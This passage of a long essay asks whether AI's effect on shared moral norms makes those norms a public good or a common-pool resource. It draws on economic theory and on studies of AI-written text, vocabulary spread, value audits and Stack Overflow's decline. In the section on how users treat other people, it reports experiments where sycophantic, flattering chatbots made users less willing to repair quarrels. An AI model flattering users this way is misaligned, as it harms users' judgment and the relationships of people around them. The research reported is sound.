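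Priests, novels and neighbours had already shaped the preferences behind the earlier figure, so we can't assume it is the true one. Some of the 60 may have been afraid of gossip, and some of the 40 who changed their minds may have learned that care homes are better than they thought. Experiments could measure how far AI moves people's priorities, but they couldn't show which priorities to count.

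Economists have a consistent answer. Their method, as Rushton (2022) describes it in *The Economic Approach to Public Funding for the Arts*, rests on consumer sovereignty, the principle that individuals are the best judges of their own preferences and well-being. On that principle, the scheme is worth 600 now and 200 later, and the analysis ends there. The problem with this answer is that any influence that changed people's tastes thoroughly enough would look harmless afterwards.

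Another answer is to count the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* warns that whoever works out these preferences may substitute their own for the citizens'. Ferdman, in *Why the intrinsic value of public goods matters*, objects more generally to treating preferences as the only moral consideration, because goods that only some citizens want, such as the humanities, are then always at risk of being underprovided.

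Dworkin's own solution was to ask whether a cultural structure is rich, meaning whether it gives people many different and complex possibilities. According to the London Review of Books, he concluded that a liberal state may support the arts as long as it does not favour one kind of art as more excellent than another. By analogy, a town could try to keep in circulation both the aunt's view of nursing at home and the case for care homes, without deciding which is right.

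This avoids asking people to price their own culture, but it isn't neutral either, because a devout community may want fewer possibilities and think itself better off with them. In *Public Funding of Controversial Art*, Michael Rushton finds it telling that Dworkin admits to starting out "by wanting to find some justification" for generous state support. Anyone who sets out to defend a rich moral culture against AI should expect the same suspicion.

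Dworkin's argument weakens Samuelson's sum more than it weakens the two tests. People whose preferences have changed can still see that nobody needs a ticket to live among their neighbours' norms. But the sum becomes unreliable when the thing being valued is large enough to change what people want. It is still useful for small decisions, such as whether to hire a hall for the birthday party, because one party will hardly change what the guests want from life.

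### Communal goods can also be public goods

A good can be communal and still fall under one of the four types, since whether people must enjoy it together is separate from whether anyone can keep them out. Goemans treats participatory goods as a type of public good in *Group Rights, Participatory Goods, and Language Policy*. Raz thought a tolerant society belonged in that category more securely than clean air does. But many communal goods are excludable, as Marmor notes. A community can cherish its solidarity while shutting some of its own members out of it, and the host of a party can turn people away.

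Conviviality fits the test of subtractability less well. When a tenth guest joins a party, he gains nine companions and each of the other guests gains one, so his use of the party adds to theirs. The Ostroms' scale runs from high subtractability to low and doesn't include goods that grow with use. The scale would apply again if the new guest were dull or the room were crowded, because his presence would then reduce the others' enjoyment. Moral conversation may be similar to the party, because a discussion of what children owe their parents is often better when someone with different experience joins in.

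Communal goods can also be underprovided. Suppose the aunt is tired and would get 10 from going home. She is getting 9 from the party, so she leaves. Each of the nine others then gets only 8 from the party and would get 8.5 from going home, so they leave too. Together the ten get 86.5, when they could have had 90 by staying. The loss occurs because the aunt ignored what her company was worth to the others, not because anyone took too much.

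Still, the incentive to neglect a communal good is weaker than with many public goods. Her company adds 18 to the party, and she receives half of that. If she paid for a street light that benefited ten people equally, she would receive only a tenth of the benefit. People also can't fully enjoy a conversation without taking part.

A moral culture contains both public goods and goods that people can only enjoy by taking part together. General honesty is a public good, but the pleasure and understanding a woman gets from arguing with her aunt require both of them to join in. If she gets equally good advice from a chatbot instead, she loses nothing as a consumer of advice, but the two women lose an activity they could only do together. Whether that matters depends on what they do with the time instead.

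Communal goods also differ in how far anyone can supply them on request. Réaume argued that no one can have a duty to participate willingly, because willingness cannot be compelled. Marmor finds this too strong, since schools teach culture to reluctant children and parents may even have a duty to love their children. He objects on moral grounds to a duty to share other people's values, because it would violate a person's autonomy. Minorities can therefore reasonably claim the material means to sustain their culture, but not that their own members must cherish it. Morauta sees no reason to rule out every duty to participate, and would weigh the interests at stake against the burden in each case. On either view, a town can fund the material means of taking part, but it would be absurd to punish people for not enjoying it.

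### How technology, law and definition change the type

The economists' criticism applies to ordinary goods as much as to moral cultures. In "Public Goods Definitions and Their Institutional Context" (1985), Tyler Cowen argued that nearly every good can be either public or private, depending on the institutions around it and the conditions in which people produce it. His later encyclopedia entry, *Public Goods*, defines excludability by the cost of keeping out people who don't pay, a cost that varies with circumstances.

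Technology is the most obvious factor that determines whether a good is excludable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of radio, which anyone with a receiver could once pick up, but which digital broadcasters can restrict to subscribers. Law also matters, since cars would become non-excludable if a government banned locks or stopped prosecuting theft. The public has to put up with the sight of other people's white socks in sandals only because the law lets people wear them. A society that cared more about onlookers' feelings could give them a right not to see it.

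Public provision may itself help to make a good public. According to the encyclopedia, Cowen reported this idea from unpublished work by Boudewijn Bouckaert. When a government supplies something free, nobody has much reason to invent a way of charging for it. People may then justify public provision by pointing out that there is no way to charge, when public provision may be the reason there isn't one.

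The type also depends on where someone draws the boundaries of the good. A chair at the father's party is a private good, the evening is a toll good, and the family's reputation for hospitality, which makes the street a little friendlier, is a public good. All three descriptions are accurate, so people will naturally emphasize the chair or the benefit to the street depending on whether they want the state to pay for family parties.

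James Buchanan argued in *Pure and Impure Public Goods* that the theory of public goods applies to any good, whatever its physical attributes, once a political group has arranged to supply it jointly. The theory could cover bread if a town decided to bake it for everyone. Economists therefore can't use the classification to discover which goods governments should supply. In *Which Goods Should Be Public?*, Buchanan again warned that many scholars had mistaken the theory of public goods for a theory of public organisation.

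The Ostroms could accept nearly all of this. They had already treated the two tests as matters of degree, which a technology such as barbed wire can change. A classification that varies with conditions can still be useful. People about to walk across a lake need to know whether it is frozen, even though that depends on the temperature. Cowen's argument defeats the claim that a good is public by its physical nature and must therefore come from the state, but a particular good can still be hard to fence off under current conditions and law.

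The economists' criticism also conflicts with part of the philosophers'. Cowen attributes publicness largely to institutions, whereas Raz thought that a tolerant society is public by its nature. Both can be right about different parts of a moral culture. A new technology could put a forum for moral debate behind a paywall, but it is hard to imagine one that would let anyone charge for the general decency of strangers.

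### Defining a commons by what people do

Commons scholars also disagree about whether the type of good should decide what counts as a commons. In *Conceptualizing the Commons*, Euler (2018) criticises defining commons as common-pool resources, a practice he attributes to Ostrom and her colleagues. His earlier conference paper, *Defining the Commons*, describes several alternatives. Some people use "commons" for anything a group owns together. Social movements often use it for resources they believe someone controls unjustly. Euler prefers to define a commons by commoning, a social practice in which people organise themselves voluntarily, as equals, to meet their needs.

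On this definition, the father's party is something like a commons if the guests agree on a date, bring the food and clear up together. It is not one if an events company does all this for them, even if they enjoy one another's company just as much.

*Dangers of Commonism, or Ostrom vs. the Commonizers* replies from the Bloomington School, the tradition the Ostroms founded. It concedes that the resources in newer commons may not be subtractable, and that the main concern is then how people provide the resource together rather than how much each takes from it. But it criticises a "radical-normative" use of "commoning", in which commons are by definition social arrangements that will make society sustainable and secure well-being. The worry is reasonable, because if a good result is part of the definition, nobody can ask whether a commons is working badly.

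Euler is right to criticize anyone who uses "commons" and "common-pool resource" as synonyms, but the two tests can still describe the resource itself. On his approach, what matters for AI values is who works out the norms. A family, congregation or school that argues over its own rules about caring for the old is doing something close to commoning, but a town whose residents mostly absorb a distant company's defaults is not, even if those defaults are wise.

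## Whether anyone can be kept out of the value environment

The private-product view and its rivals can both be right about exclusion, because a company can close a user's account and still be unable to exclude anyone from its model's effects on a society's norms.

The four-type table leaves out whether people can avoid a good they don't want. A broadcaster can't easily stop anyone from hearing a weather forecast, but anyone can switch it off. A school can expel a pupil, but a pupil who wants to leave may have to stay until the law lets her go. So how easily people can be excluded and how easily they can escape vary separately. Economists had little reason to record escape, because they wanted to know whether a seller could make people pay. But escape matters a great deal for values, because people who dislike a norm complain that they are stuck with it and rarely that somebody has denied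 it to them.

### AI text that readers did not ask for

People who have never used a chatbot still read text that chatbots helped to write. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages with at least 500 characters of main text contained writing that AI had generated or edited. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and corrects for AI detectors' mistakes, since they flag some human writing and miss some machine writing. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

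The typical reader probably sees less AI text than this. The share was 11.6% on the best-connected sites, such as those of Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5% on the least connected, which include those of a German hair salon and a Louisville dog-walking service. The estimate also doesn't distinguish between pages a chatbot wrote from scratch and pages it only revised.

In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran a detector on 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 and found AI text in about 9%. Use was heavy in weather reports and light in articles about religion, which suggests that the overall figure overstates AI's part in moral discussion. But in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and only 0.7% of news articles.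 Russell and colleagues also checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found disclosures of AI use in only 7.

Institutions and ordinary citizens write with AI too. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that by late 2024 AI had contributed about 18% of the text in American consumers' financial complaints, up to 24% in corporate press releases and nearly 14% in United Nations press releases. These figures measure exposure to AI text, some of which conveys little moral outlook, such as a bank customer's complaint about an overdraft fee.

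### From chatbots into speech

People can paste AI text into an email without absorbing any of it, so *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examines unscripted speech in podcasts for words that ChatGPT overuses. The newest version covers 824,634 episodes published up to April 2026. For each word, the researchers compared its use with that of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

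From 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than the comparison predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). The rise was 32% in education podcasts and 31% in business podcasts, but only 9% in a sample of all categories, and the word became slightly rarer in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT overused most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

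An experiment with 496 people showed how this might happen. They played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot instructed to prefer one of two synonyms, such as "mug" over "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

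But many podcasters presumably use ChatGPT themselves, so the study doesn't show that its words reached people who don't. To model that indirect spread, Yakura and colleagues simulate people who copy the words of those they are connected to, along with one speaker whose own words never change. If that speaker has very many connections, as a popular chatbot does, its words spread to people who have no direct contact with it. The simulation makes indirect spread plausible, but it can't show how much has occurred.

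An older study comes closer to measuring it. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 219 pairs of people discuss a policy issue by text message. Some participants, chosen at random, could send replies suggested by Google's software. These suggestions tend to be cheerful. When one person used more of them, the other wrote more positively, even in messages written without suggestions.

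This effect on bystanders supports the argument, but it was only just statistically significant (p = 0.031). In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, the messages that people wrote themselves had much the same tone whether the AI's suggestions were positive, negative or absent. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that AI affects people who merely read its text, because people match the tone of those they deal with. Their argument is reasonable, but the two experiments suggest that the effect may be weak.

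### How users treat other people

AI can also affect people who don't use it, whatever they read or believe, by changing how its users treat them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people, in which a single conversation with a flattering AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. If the daughter has quarrelled with her brother over the care home and a chatbot assures her that she handled it well, he may not get an apology. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five further studies with 3,075 people, and its title gives the main finding.

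The effect of an agreeable chatbot seems to depend on the situation. In Cheng's experiments it made people less conciliatory in a quarrel, but in Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, it made them more agreeable in a debate. In that study, 83 people discussed economic growth and the environment with a chatbot, and then with a person who disagreed with them. Those whose chatbot had always agreed with them voiced agreement with the person in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after a balanced chatbot and 31% after one that always objected. The human opponent was a research assistant working from a script, so the study could not show whether users' manners influenced anyone else's.

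Some of the best evidence about norms of conduct comes from automatic steering, a much simpler technology than an AI model. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had pairs of people remotely drive robotic vehicles in a task where they needed to give way to each other. Automatic steering made people less likely to give way in return when their partner had done so. According to a review by Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, this effect persisted after the researchers switched the automatic steering off.

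In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose the term "norm leakage" for habits that people carry from chatbots into their dealings with one another. Yasseri and colleagues caution that a habit that outlasts an encounter is not yet a social norm. A norm also requires shared expectations that people reinforce in one another, and showing that such expectations exist would take much longer studies.

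Not every study has found an influence. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave small awards to Reddit users from an account that was either plainly a bot or apparently human, and compared them with users who got nothing, 2,442 cases in all. Some awards came with praise for the recipient's "moral intuition and integrity". Recipients did not post more, and those praised for their morals did not use noticeably more moral language. Oda and colleagues acknowledge that one line of praise is a far weaker influence than a long conversation, but the result is still a reason not to assume that everything a bot does will spread.

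### The gap between words and values

A woman can start saying "delve" without changing her beliefs about her duty to her father. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) distinguish a regularity in how people use words from a norm that they hold one another to, and propose a ladder of evidence that runs from changes in vocabulary up to changes in concepts. The podcast findings belong near the bottom. A shift from saying that a family had "abandoned" a parent to saying that it had "found a placement" would be higher up, because each phrase carries a judgement.

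Some research does measure moral judgement directly. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate the wrongness of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then tried to change their minds. On a nine-point scale, ratings for acts it condemned rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and stood at 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings for acts it excused fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and then to 7.0. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out such drift as the explanation.

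However, that chatbot had instructions to persuade, and everyone whose judgement shifted had talked to it. The evidence about moral judgement therefore comes from users, and the evidence that bears on non-users is about words, tone and manners. A study could address this gap by following people who don't use chatbots but have relatives who do, and testing whether their moral views shift.

The gap leaves AI's contribution to the value environment uncertain, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can be kept out of that environment. Norms reached bystanders long before chatbots existed. If AI changes those norms only slightly, the change will be just as hard to keep from bystanders.

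### Why refusing to use AI is not enough

Suppose the brother decides to keep AI out of his life. He can decline to open an account, but he can't reliably recognise AI text in his newspaper, and he would do little better with messages from his friends. In the experiment with suggested replies, people's guesses about how often their partner had used them correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22).

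Better labels would solve that problem, but he would still face a worse one. Even if he rejects every argument for care homes, he needs relatives who will share the night shifts. The change in the value environment affects him through those relatives, without changing his own beliefs.

People have some power to resist an influence they recognise. After journalists and social media users identified "delve" as a mark of AI writing, its use in podcasts fell back, ending up 35% below the predicted level in the sample of all categories. This may be partly because OpenAI's newer models use the word less. Dropping a word is also easy, since people can say "explore" instead without anyone else's cooperation.

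### One value environment or many

Many public goods have boundaries, and the value environment may have them too. A flood barrier protects every house behind it, including those whose owners paid nothing, but it doesn't protect the next town. Economists call a good that is shared only within a place or group a local public good. The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that people can choose among local public goods by choosing where to live. A town can't exclude a resident from its flood protection, but it can tax everyone who lives behind the barrier, so the boundary partly limits the protection to people who pay. The argument assumes that there are many towns and that people can move easily between them.

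Moral norms are often local in this sense. If the members of a congregation visit one another's sick parents, every member benefits, but the family across the street may get no visitors. A group can also withhold the benefits of its norms from people within reach, as when shopkeepers deal honestly with members of their own group and cheat outsiders. This is exclusion, but it requires many people to act together, and no seller of AI can bring it about by closing an account.

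Groups can escape the value environment more easily than individuals can. Old Order Amish congregations decide together which technologies their members may use, so a member who avoids a device lives among others who avoid it too. Tiebout's assumption that people can move between communities fits congregations fairly well, because people can change congregations. It fits languages and families badly, since someone who wants relatives with different expectations, for example, can't move to another family.

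Exposure to AI differs between communities, though not always in the way one would expect. Visokay and colleagues found less AI text on non-English pages than on English ones. Russell and colleagues found the reverse in American newspapers, with AI text in 31% of articles in other languages, mostly Spanish, and in 8% of those in English. Using a minority language may therefore not protect a community from exposure. A popular model also answers in dozens of languages, so it can bring similar value settings to societies that rarely read each other's newspapers.

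Privacy and personalization don't necessarily divide the environment further, into one for each user. The brother can't overhear his sister's chatbot, and hers may give different advice from her aunt's, but people can have different conversations and still change in the same direction. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants became more accepting of seeking friendship from chatbots and of telling them intimate things. Personalizing the model made no significant difference to either change.

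Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Epistemic Risks* that feedback between people and AI is already making thought more uniform and could also fragment it. Both could happen at different levels: two countries that use the same models might grow more alike, while a brother and sister whose chatbots have learned their separate tastes find less to agree on. There are probably many overlapping value environments, with the family's inside the congregation's and both inside those of a language and a country. The people in each one would find it hard to close off, and a good deal of influence gets in from outside.

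### State blocking and open weights

A government can exclude people from a model even when the company wants to serve them. China blocks ChatGPT. Italy's data protection authority acted against it in 2023, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about a month. Determined users can often get round blocks with software that disguises their location, so blocking makes access harder but not impossible.

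Blocking a foreign model also slows the most direct route by which it could affect a country's norms, but leaves open other routes, such as imported films, translated articles and relatives abroad. Blocking doesn't help a citizen who wants to escape AI altogether, because a domestic model can replace the blocked one, perhaps with values that the government prefers.

Open weights make it harder for both regulators and developers to exclude anyone. In January 2025 the Italian authority ordered a block on the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. That same month DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so any firm with enough computers could run R1 without the company's app. Neither the authority nor DeepSeek can recall those copies. DeepSeek also can't cut off a user who misuses R1 on someone else's machine, or retire the model as OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Small models can run on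 a laptop, but the largest need expensive servers, and companies that rent out those servers can still turn customers away.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also gives up control over the values the model expresses. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on which the original followed Chinese censorship. A congregation could similarly adapt an open model to its own teaching, which would make it easier to maintain a local value environment. But open weights also let anyone fill a forum with machine-written posts, and no developer can cut off their access to the model, so groups have less control over the text that reaches them from outside.

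### Excludability by object

| | Can anyone keep others out? | Can someone who objects avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Access to a closed model** | Yes, cheaply | Usually, unless an employer or school requires it |
| **Access to an open-weight model** | Only from hosted copies, or where hardware is too expensive | Usually, as with a closed model |
| **Value settings** | Only while the developer keeps the weights | In one's own conversations, but not in text that others produce with the model |
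| **Value environment** | Hardly at all within a community, and partly between communities | Rarely, short of leaving the community |

It is therefore difficult to exclude people from the value environment, at least within each community, so it is neither a private good nor a toll good in the four-type table. It could be a public good or a common-pool resource, but excludability can't be used to tell which, because exclusion is difficult for both.

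## Whether use of AI leaves less of the value environment for others

Subtractability therefore has to decide whether the value environment is a public good or a common-pool resource.

Four parts of the value environment could plausibly shrink: the diversity of views people hold and voice, the public contributions others learn from, the trust people place in one another's words, and the attention they can give one another. A fall in any of these might look like depletion, but a resource can shrink for reasons other than being used up.

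### Three ways for a resource to shrink

People can reduce what a resource offers others by taking some of it (catching a fish), polluting it (filling the air with factory smoke) or neglecting it (failing to repaint a village hall).

In the theory of sinks, pollution counts as use, so evidence of pollution favours the view that the value environment is a common-pool resource. Evidence of neglect favours the view that it is a public good.

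Two thought experiments help to tell the processes apart. If people used AI as much as they do now but nobody else ever saw what it produced, pollution would stop, while subtraction and neglect would continue. If people instead went on contributing exactly as they did before AI, however much they used it, only neglect would stop.

An online forum for people who look after ailing parents could get worse because machine-written posts bury the good ones, or because the people who wrote the good ones stop posting. Removing the machine-written posts would fix the first problem but do little about the second.

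### Diversity in creative work

The most detailed evidence on diversity comes from *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026). The study compared 11 arrangements, from people working alone to AI doing everything, and collected about 50 answers to each of eight tasks under each arrangement, 4,400 in all. Some tasks were to write a one-sentence hypothesis about an odd event, such as stars vanishing one by one, and others were to write a story of three to five sentences containing three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send".

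They measured diversity by using software to estimate the average difference in meaning between two randomly drawn answers. As a check, three people grouped some of the answers by the idea each expressed. The number of groups closely tracked the software's scores (correlation 0.98).

Suppose that a share x of people copy the AI's answer and the rest write their own. The diversity of the whole collection is then

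D(x) = (1 − x)²D_H + 2x(1 − x)D_AH + x²D_A,

where D_H is the average difference between two human answers, D_A the difference between two AI answers, and D_AH the difference between one of each. Each term covers one kind of pair that could come up in a random draw.

In one test, a single model's answers scored 0.33 for diversity, on a scale where people's answers scored 1. Asked why the stars were vanishing, people attributed it to an artist erasing an illusion, a passing cloud and energy-sucking aliens. In three AI answers, the causes were a sheet of dark matter, a sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

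If an AI answer differs from a human one as much as two human answers differ from each other, D_AH is also 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − 0.67x². Diversity is then 0.96 when a quarter of people copy the AI's answer, 0.83 when half do, 0.62 when three quarters do and 0.33 when everybody does. When Nguyen and colleagues let people choose, half accepted the AI's answer and diversity was 0.84, close to the formula's 0.83.

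Diversity falls faster as more people copy, because a copy reduces diversity only when there is another copy to match it. The first person to copy does almost no harm, so nobody has much reason to hold back. People also had good reasons to copy, since those who had the option produced work of 24% higher quality on average than people working alone, and took 40% less time.

Copying the AI takes no ideas away from other people. If 50 people out of 100 copy, removing their answers leaves 50 that differ from one another as much as they would have if nobody had copied. So the fall in average difference is a mild form of pollution, because the copies dilute the collection. But there is also neglect, because the answers that the 50 copiers would have written are still missing. Participants worked separately, so the experiment could not show whether AI also narrows the ideas of people who don't use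 it.

The results depended heavily on the design. The table shows a smaller test on two of the hypothesis tasks, in which the "mix" used ten models with personas, such as a crime-novel enthusiast from Washington.

| Arrangement | Diversity (people alone = 1) | Distinct ideas in 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| **People work alone** | 1.00 | 7.5 |
| **People copy one model** | 0.33 | 1.8 |
| **People copy a mix of models and personas** | 0.95 | 7.2 |
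| **One model suggests ideas, people write** | 0.98 | 7.7 |
| **A mix suggests ideas, people write** | 1.05 | 8.5 |

In the main study too, diversity generally stayed higher when people wrote the final version themselves. When AI wrote the stories alone, giving one model personas raised diversity by 0.31, and adding four other models raised it by a further 0.15. A single company could therefore restore much of the lost variety in stories by giving its model personas.

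This would be harder to do with moral advice. A random persona is harmless in a story about a stamp, but the daughter may not want advice about her father's care to be based on a randomly chosen moral outlook, even if the policy would keep a million families' decisions more varied.

The study extends *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), which found that AI improved individual people's stories but made the stories more alike.

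Both studies concern creative work, where variety is usually welcome. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that variation in AI output is good or bad only relative to a purpose. A model that answers a question about chronic pain should be consistent about dangerous doses but offer a range of treatments. Few people would mind if everyone agreed that nurses must not hit patients, but many would regret it if everyone came to think alike about what children owe their parents.

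### Whether models share the same leanings

AI could narrow the range of moral views if the popular models lean the same way and their users come to share that leaning. Several audits have tested for a common leaning.

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit advice forums. Each model had to choose between two options, such as moving to a city for a more fulfilling life or staying in a small town for stability. GPT-4o had labelled each option with its main value, and the researchers grouped these labels into four broad values. Of these four values, all three models chose connection and benevolence least often, and they favoured exploration and growth over it.

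The three companies' models therefore share a leaning, but the audit did not compare their choices with people's. Perhaps most people would also tell a stranger to take the job in the city. The labels also allow only one value per option, although the daughter might choose a care home both to protect her own health and to keep her father safe.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared models with people in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 judgments from the forum's users. For each dilemma, they asked ten models for a verdict and a reason as many times as there were human replies. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the human top ten. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

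The models matched people fairly well when people agreed with one another. On the most divisive dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, because the models often gave the same verdict every time. People probably want advice most on these dilemmas.

Mixing models helped much less here than in the creative tasks. A panel of all the models reduced the average gap only to 22 points, from 25 for the best single models. The measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models' moral judgments have more in common than their stories do. Prompting a model with values that people tend to mention on the topic worked better, improving its agreement with people by 64%.

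One person asked the same question 30 times would also give a narrow set of reasons, so the concentration is partly a result of a few advisers replacing thousands. That doesn't make it less important, because millions of people consult the same few models.

The audits differ on which values models favor. In Chen's forced choices, models sacrificed connection most readily. But in the explanations that Russo and colleagues collected, care was the second most common value for models, at 12.7% of mentions compared with 3.9% for people, and Kirgis found that models judged breaches of care more harshly than Americans did. A model may mention care often and still recommend an option that sacrifices connection. The safest conclusion is that models resemble one another more than people do, but which values they collectively favor depends on how researchers measure this.

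### Whether users converge

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested how a conversation affects people's values. They preregistered the study and recruited 200 American adults. In each of three rounds, participants read a real person's request for advice, wrote a reply of at least 30 words, and answered a questionnaire about their own values. One request came from a 23-year-old who provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability and had just signed a lease two hours away.

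AI appeared only in the second round. Three groups of 50 people talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. A fourth group of 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the request.

The questionnaire follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which sorts values into openness to change (O), self-enhancement (E), conservation (C) and self-transcendence (T). Self-enhancement covers achievement and power, conservation covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence covers concern for others. Rahman and colleagues combined the scores into a measure of personal focus,

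(4O + 3E)/7 − (C + T)/2,

which is positive when someone gives more weight to personal interests than to social ones. The weights reflect the number of questions about each value.

Between the first and second rounds, personal focus rose more in the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini groups than in the group that only read, by 0.43, 0.38 and 0.31 points respectively. These are small to medium effects (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37, where d is the difference divided by the standard deviation among participants). Most of the change came from higher scores on self-enhancement, and people reported about as much concern for others as before. By the third round, which had a new request and no AI, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

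People can all move in one direction without becoming more alike. If the aunt, the daughter and the brother start with personal focus scores of −1.0, 0.2 and 0.9, and a chatbot raises each score by 0.4, they end at −0.6, 0.6 and 1.3. The aunt and the brother are still 1.9 apart.

The participants seem to have moved in roughly this way. Rahman and colleagues detected no convergence in which values people put first. The chat groups' advice was also no more alike than the reading group's, although each person borrowed words and ideas from their own conversation. The request people were answering explained 81% of the variation in a simplified map of the advice, while their group explained 0.6%.

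Participants who had talked with a model did become more alike in one respect. In the third round, they differed less in how strongly they ranked some values above others, and the spread shrank by 39% of its original size relative to the reading group. This is a real narrowing, but two people can hold opposite priorities equally strongly. The study could also have missed some convergence. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, and the sample was too small to reliably detect a change of less than about 23 degrees in how widely people's priorities spread around it.

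The experiment is therefore good evidence of influence but not of depletion. As far as the study could measure, the participants' range of priorities stayed as wide as before, and their average recovered within the session. In that respect, the effect was more like congestion on a radio band than overfishing. Nothing suggests that people outside the conversation had fewer values to draw on afterwards.

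A brief shift in priorities can have lasting effects. If the daughter signs a contract with a care home ten minutes after talking to a chatbot, her father will live there long after her priorities have returned to normal. Enough decisions like this could change what family members expect of one another. That would move the value environment in a direction some people would welcome, but it would not necessarily reduce what the environment contains.

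The experiment also had no group that talked to a person. A ten-minute conversation with a friend might move people's priorities as far, and perhaps in the same direction. Talking to the AI took nearly four minutes longer than reading, so the extra time for thought may explain some of the shift. A single conversation can't show whether such shifts add up over years of daily use, though when Teng and colleagues instructed a chatbot to persuade people, it changed participants' moral judgments for at least two weeks.

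### Public contributions after ChatGPT

The clearest decline in public contributions is at the programmers' site Stack Overflow. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compared the site with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% relative to these sites. In a later version of the study, published in 2024, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs put the fall at about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release. Posts received similar votes before and after the release, so people had not simply stopped asking poor questions.

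That early fall now looks small. According to KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), users asked 109,120 questions in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, and 969 in September 2026. The monthly number had already nearly halved from its peak of 207,169 in March 2014 before ChatGPT existed, so AI is not the only cause. Many users blame moderators who closed questions quickly and an unfriendly tone towards beginners. But the decline became far steeper after 2022, while AI tools were spreading among developers. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using them in the site's annual survey rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

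Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. Among questions about the programming language Python, the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The researchers conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first while complex knowledge persists.

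Advanced questions "persist" only as a share of all questions. If the same percentages applied to the whole site, their number would have fallen from about 16,400 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025, a drop of 86%.

This looks like neglect. A chatbot that learns from an old answer leaves it in place, so nothing has been subtracted. Pollution is also an unlikely explanation, because Stack Overflow banned AI-written posts soon after ChatGPT's release. The ban was imperfect, but it came fairly close to the thought experiment in which nobody else sees what AI produces, and people still stopped asking questions there. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets an answer in seconds, but the exchange stays private. On Stack Overflow, someone with the same problem two years later would have found the answer, along with a comment warning that it no longer worked in the newer version.

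### Whether the discussion has moved elsewhere

A drop in questions on one site does not necessarily mean less shared knowledge, since programmers may be asking them elsewhere. The questions do not seem to have moved to Reddit. *Beyond Code* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Burtch, Lee and Chen in which ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, where activity should have risen if the questions had moved there. Some of the discussion may have gone to GitHub, where programmers share code, or to the forums of individual software projects.

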